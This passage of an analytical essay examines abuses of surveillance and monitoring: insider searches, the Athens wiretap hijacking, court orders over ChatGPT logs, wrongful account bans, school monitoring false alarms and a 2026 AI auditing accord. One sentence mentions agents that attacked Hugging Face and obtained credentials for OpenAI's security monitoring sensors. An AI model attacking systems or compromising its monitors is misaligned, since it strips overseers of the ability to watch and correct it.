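Both reviews compared surveillance with the alternatives, which AI companies rarely do when they describe a success. A provider that catches a fraudster by searching a year of logs should ask whether preserving his records from the first complaint onward would have been enough. Some cases would still need the older logs. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2015 that bulk collection was valuable mainly because it kept records of past communications that nobody had known would matter.

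### Searches by insiders

People who can search an archive for work can also search it for personal reasons. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a senator about 12 substantiated cases since 2003 in which staff had intentionally misused the agency's surveillance systems. In one case, on his first day with access, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. An audit of searches uncovered this. In another, an employee listened to the calls of several foreign women over about five years before one of them told a colleague of her suspicions. The second case involved live interception, so insiders can misuse live monitoring as well as archives.

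Twelve cases in a decade is very few for such a large agency, but the figure includes only people who were caught or confessed. Medine's board found no significant intentional misuse of the phone records database and attributed the rule violations there mainly to the system's complexity and size. That finding is consistent with the inspector general's letter, which covered all of the agency's surveillance systems.

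The FBI's problem was mostly overbroad searches. The surveillance court that supervises Section 702 described one search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst suspected foreign influence, but Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of the search terms were sufficiently linked to it. According to the Brennan Center's excerpts, improper searches related to civil unrest "numbered in the tens of thousands" between November 2020 and December 2021.

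Searches for Americans have since become much rarer. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports more than 57,000 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had reported up to 3.4 million in 2021, although it counted them differently then. That year it changed a setting that had automatically included Section 702 data in its staff's searches, and it began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches. Because the counting method changed, it is impossible to say exactly how much each reform helped, but the old default probably caused many searches that no agent specifically wanted. The totals also don't show how many of the remaining searches were improper.

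Local police have weaker controls. The Associated Press found in 2016 that, over three years, American police forces had fired or suspended employees, or accepted their resignations, more than 325 times for misusing confidential databases. In Sedgwick, Kansas, a police chief used a network of licence plate cameras 228 times in about four months to track his former girlfriend and her new partner, entering false reasons when the system prompted him for one.

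Search logs are of little use if nobody reviews them. In 2020 California's state auditor found that none of the four police agencies it examined had properly audited searches of their license plate databases. The Los Angeles police, one of the four, had about 320 million images, and 99.9% of them showed vehicles that weren't on any wanted list when the camera recorded them.

Documented cases of AI company staff looking up particular users are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the companies control the access records and a user would rarely learn of a search. Staff at other technology companies have done it. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2023 that an employee of Ring, which makes home security cameras, had watched thousands of videos from the cameras of at least 81 women. His searches would have been much harder if Ring had given staff access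 only to the recordings they needed.

### Theft and new uses for old records

Outsiders can steal any records a company keeps. In 2024 AT&T disclosed that hackers had copied call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers, mostly from a six-month period in 2022. The records showed who had been in contact with whom, but not what they said or wrote. The theft took place in April 2024, so AT&T could have prevented it by deleting the records after a year.

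An archive can also be used in ways that the people recorded in it never expected. In 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 licence plate cameras across the country for a woman's car, including cameras in states where abortion is legal. The officer's stated reason was that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but documents published later described an investigation into the death of the foetus. Cities that had installed the cameras to find stolen cars had in effect made them available for such searches too.

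Medine called this danger "mission creep". Access controls don't prevent it, since the officer who searches may have full permission. A rule that sets the permitted purposes in advance would help more, especially if the software blocks searches for any other purpose.

### When interception equipment served someone else

Live systems can be hijacked too. Phone companies in many countries have to build equipment that lets them copy a customer's calls to the police. From about August 2004 until March 2005, unknown intruders used this equipment at Vodafone Greece to listen to more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis describe how in *The Athens Affair* (2007):

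1. Ericsson, which made Vodafone's exchanges, had supplied a software upgrade that contained the functions for tapping calls.
2. Vodafone had not yet installed the separate system that police and staff would use to order taps, which would also have recorded each order.
3. The intruders planted hidden software that used the tapping functions directly and sent copies of calls to prepaid phones.
4. In January 2005 an update to the hidden software stopped some text messages from arriving. Customers complained, and Ericsson eventually found the intrusion.

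Vodafone removed the wiretapping software before the authorities could trace who was using it. Later that year, the company wiped the access logs of two servers during an upgrade and destroyed old visitor books on schedule. Deleting these records helped protect the spies, although deletion usually protects the people under surveillance. Records of what customers said and records of who operated the taps therefore need different retention periods.

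Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, broke into several American phone companies. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance. A foreign government could use that surveillance information to learn which of its agents the Americans were watching.

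The intruders in Vodafone's Greek network could hear only calls made after they broke in, whereas someone who steals an archive can read what people said years earlier. Still, the Greek intrusion lasted for months and reached people Vodafone had never been ordered to tap. Salt Typhoon took both stored records and live communications, so one company can face both risks.

An AI provider that builds a live monitor with access to every session should expect intruders to target it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If a live monitor can also pause tasks or approve actions, an intruder who hijacks it could do more than one who hijacks a phone tap. The provider should therefore keep records of access to the monitor where its operators cannot alter them.

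### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want chat logs as evidence of what ChatGPT does with their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered consumer chats and ordinary API traffic, including chats that users had deleted.

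The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their data. It also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and the version for universities. Someone who, in June 2025, deleted a chat about an illness had no such protection, although OpenAI normally promised to erase deleted chats within 30 days. This is good evidence that not storing data is a stronger safeguard than promising to delete it.

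The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs, effective 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 website domains the publishers had named, wherever their users were. OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can access the preserved data, and only to meet legal obligations.

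The order shows that a court can turn a 30-day retention period into an indefinite one without suspecting any of the users. The later arrangement for the named domains was much narrower, and the court could have started with something similar.

### The order to hand over 20 million chats

In the same lawsuit, the news organisations also sought access to chats, first asking for 120 million conversations, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, but later offered only the conversations in it that a keyword search linked to the news organisations' work. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

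The judges wanted unrelated chats because OpenAI argues that its use of the articles was fair. Whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers depends partly on what people ordinarily use it for, which a search for copied articles wouldn't show. This is a reasonable argument for a random sample, but not necessarily for one of 20 million. If a use accounts for 1% of chats, a sample of 100,000 could estimate that share to within about 0.06 percentage points, though measuring very rare events would take a far larger sample.

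Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but thought those interests were protected by the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the chats. He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. The ruling thus gave stored conversations less protection than secretly intercepted ones, much as American surveillance law does.

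The sample left out some of the most sensitive material. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, so it doesn't contain the chats that users deleted in 2025. The firm also says it is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed personal details. Even with names removed, someone who described her job, town and divorce in the same conversation might still be identifiable.

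Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complains that nobody notified the users or gave them a say. It refers to 20 million users, but the order covers 20 million conversations, and some people probably had several. The complaint about notice is still strong. OpenAI argued for its users' privacy, but it also had its own reasons to keep the evidence from the publishers.

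PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes an October 2026 filing in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The publishers are also looking for less obvious forms of competition, so the figure doesn't measure the sample's full value to them. The court had not ruled on OpenAI's argument at the time of the filing.

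Wang had meanwhile ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. At the earlier rate they would contain about 106 verbatim copies, but the number should be higher if the filter worked. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, report that the parties had yet to settle the privacy protections and that OpenAI had only recently discovered these chats. It is hard to be confident that a company will delete everything it promises to delete if it can overlook this many conversations.

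In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They accuse it of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its logs and training data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the publishers rely partly on an employee's testimony that they say contradicts the company's earlier claims. These are one side's allegations, but they show why a provider should set its deletion schedule before a dispute begins, since deletion that protects users can later look like destroying evidence.

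### Warrants for chats and leaks

In October 2025 Forbes reported the first publicly known case of investigators using a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. Federal agents in Maine were investigating the administrator of a child abuse website, who had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts he had given ChatGPT. The agents used those prompts to ask OpenAI who he was, although they already had other clues to his identity.

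The warrant was narrow because investigators knew the exact text and were looking for one person. A warrant for everyone who had asked about a poison would expose students, novelists and worried parents. As with the geofence warrant in *Chatrie*, the loss of privacy would depend on how many innocent people matched the search and how much of their history the company disclosed.

A judge must approve a warrant before police can use it to obtain chats, but OpenAI's published count of government requests doesn't show how well this safeguard works. The public would also need to know how often judges narrowed requests, how often OpenAI challenged them, and how many crimes the requests helped solve.

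Leaks have exposed far more chats than the known warrants have. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it. That August, Forbes found that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, after users pressed a button to share them. Many of those users probably expected only people with the link to read the chat. Rules about employees' access would not have prevented either leak, but shorter retention would have reduced the DeepSeek leak, and a clear warning to users would have reduced the Grok one.

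### Wrongful bans

The most common misuse of live monitoring may be a mistake that nobody corrects. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. The photos were backed up to Google, whose software flagged them as child abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. He lost his email, his phone number and years of family photos, and without a working phone or email he was hard for the investigating officer to contact. Police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account even after The New York Times asked about it.

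There was some reason for Google's software and reviewers to flag the image. The more serious failure came later, when the company had strong evidence of a mistake and did not act on it.

AI companies publish little that would show how often they ban users by mistake. Anthropic's transparency page reports that in the second half of 2025 it banned about 1.45 million accounts, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans. It therefore granted about 3% of appeals and reversed about 0.1% of bans. Neither percentage reliably estimates the share of bans that were mistaken, because many banned accounts probably belong to spammers who never appeal, while some innocent users may give up or not notice that they can. If the same company makes and reviews the decisions, its reviewers may also repeat its mistakes. Having outsiders review a random sample of all bans, including those nobody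 appealed, would give a much better estimate.

### False alarms in schools

Schools offer some of the clearest counts of false alarms from live monitoring. Many American school districts pay companies such as Gaggle to scan what pupils write in their school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm and alert staff. In 2025 the Associated Press analysed records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials decided that almost two-thirds of these were not a problem, and more than 200 were false alarms caused by homework.

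On these figures, a little over a third of the alerts were useful, far better than the 8% in the earlier base-rate example. School officials may reasonably tolerate many false alarms if one of the other alerts prevents a suicide. But the count doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out pupils who use a private phone or write nothing down. A valid alert also doesn't prove that the response helped.

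The harm from a false alarm depends on how adults respond. The Associated Press describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans while classmates were teasing her about her appearance. Monitoring software flagged the joke, and she was arrested, strip-searched and held overnight. A teacher could have read the whole exchange, talked to her and dealt with the joke without the police. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 cases of pupils being taken to hospital for involuntary psychiatric assessment. Some of those assessments may have been justified, but forcing one on a child is a serious intervention even when the child needs help.

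Live monitoring also creates records, which can be released by mistake. A school district in Vancouver, Washington, scanned pupils' messages and other writing to protect them. When The Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked about the monitoring, the district accidentally sent reporters almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents that the scanning had collected, including private poems and notes about depression.

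### What protects people from their overseers

The evidence for the main safeguards is uneven.

| Abuse | Safeguard | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Staff look up people they know | Access logs | Good when someone audits them, as at the NSA; poor when staff can enter any reason |
| Officials search too widely | Narrow defaults and prior approval | Fairly good: FBI searches fell sharply, though the counting also changed |
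| Thieves, litigants or officials exploit old records | Not storing them | Strong: nobody can take what a company doesn't have |
| The same | Deletion after a set period | Moderate: a court can suspend it, and a company can overlook data |
| Police ask for too much | Warrants | Unclear for AI chats, because few figures are public |
| Intruders hijack live equipment | Separate records of every use | The Greek case shows the cost of not having them, rather than how well they work |
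| Companies ban or block innocent users | Notice and appeal | Weak: the companies judge their own mistakes |
| Overseers exaggerate their results | Outside reviewers with access to the files | Good: the 2014 review found almost no benefit from the phone records |

Outside review works only while the reviewers are independent. The American board had five members when it examined the phone records. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, and only one member remained when the board endorsed Section 702 in April 2026. Nextgov reports that this raised questions about the board's independence. The endorsement may be correct, but no other member was left to dissent, as two members had from parts of the 2014 report.

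### The auditors that AI companies agreed to hire

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes outside review. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board of directors.

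In December the companies set deadlines, with SpaceX replacing xAI on the list. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Because the standards are due a month after the hiring deadline, the auditors may at first have little to measure the companies against.

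The accord is about models more than users. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports its terms in detail. The controls are supposed to monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to stop models from hacking other systems. The auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The reported terms don't mention users' privacy, retention periods, wrongful bans or police referrals.

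An auditor could interpret "monitoring" broadly enough to include classifiers that look for users building weapons or planning cyberattacks. The auditor would still be checking whether the classifiers work as the company intended, so a system designed to read too many conversations could pass. The auditor would also be chosen by the company and work for it, unlike the American board, which investigated government agencies at Congress's request.

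The companies could add user monitoring to the auditors' contracts without changing the accord. An auditor could then check a random sample of flagged conversations and bans, compare staff searches with the reasons given for them, and test whether deleted chats are gone. The auditor would have to read some private conversations, but a few thousand would be enough for useful estimates, far fewer than the 20 million that OpenAI had to give the publishers.
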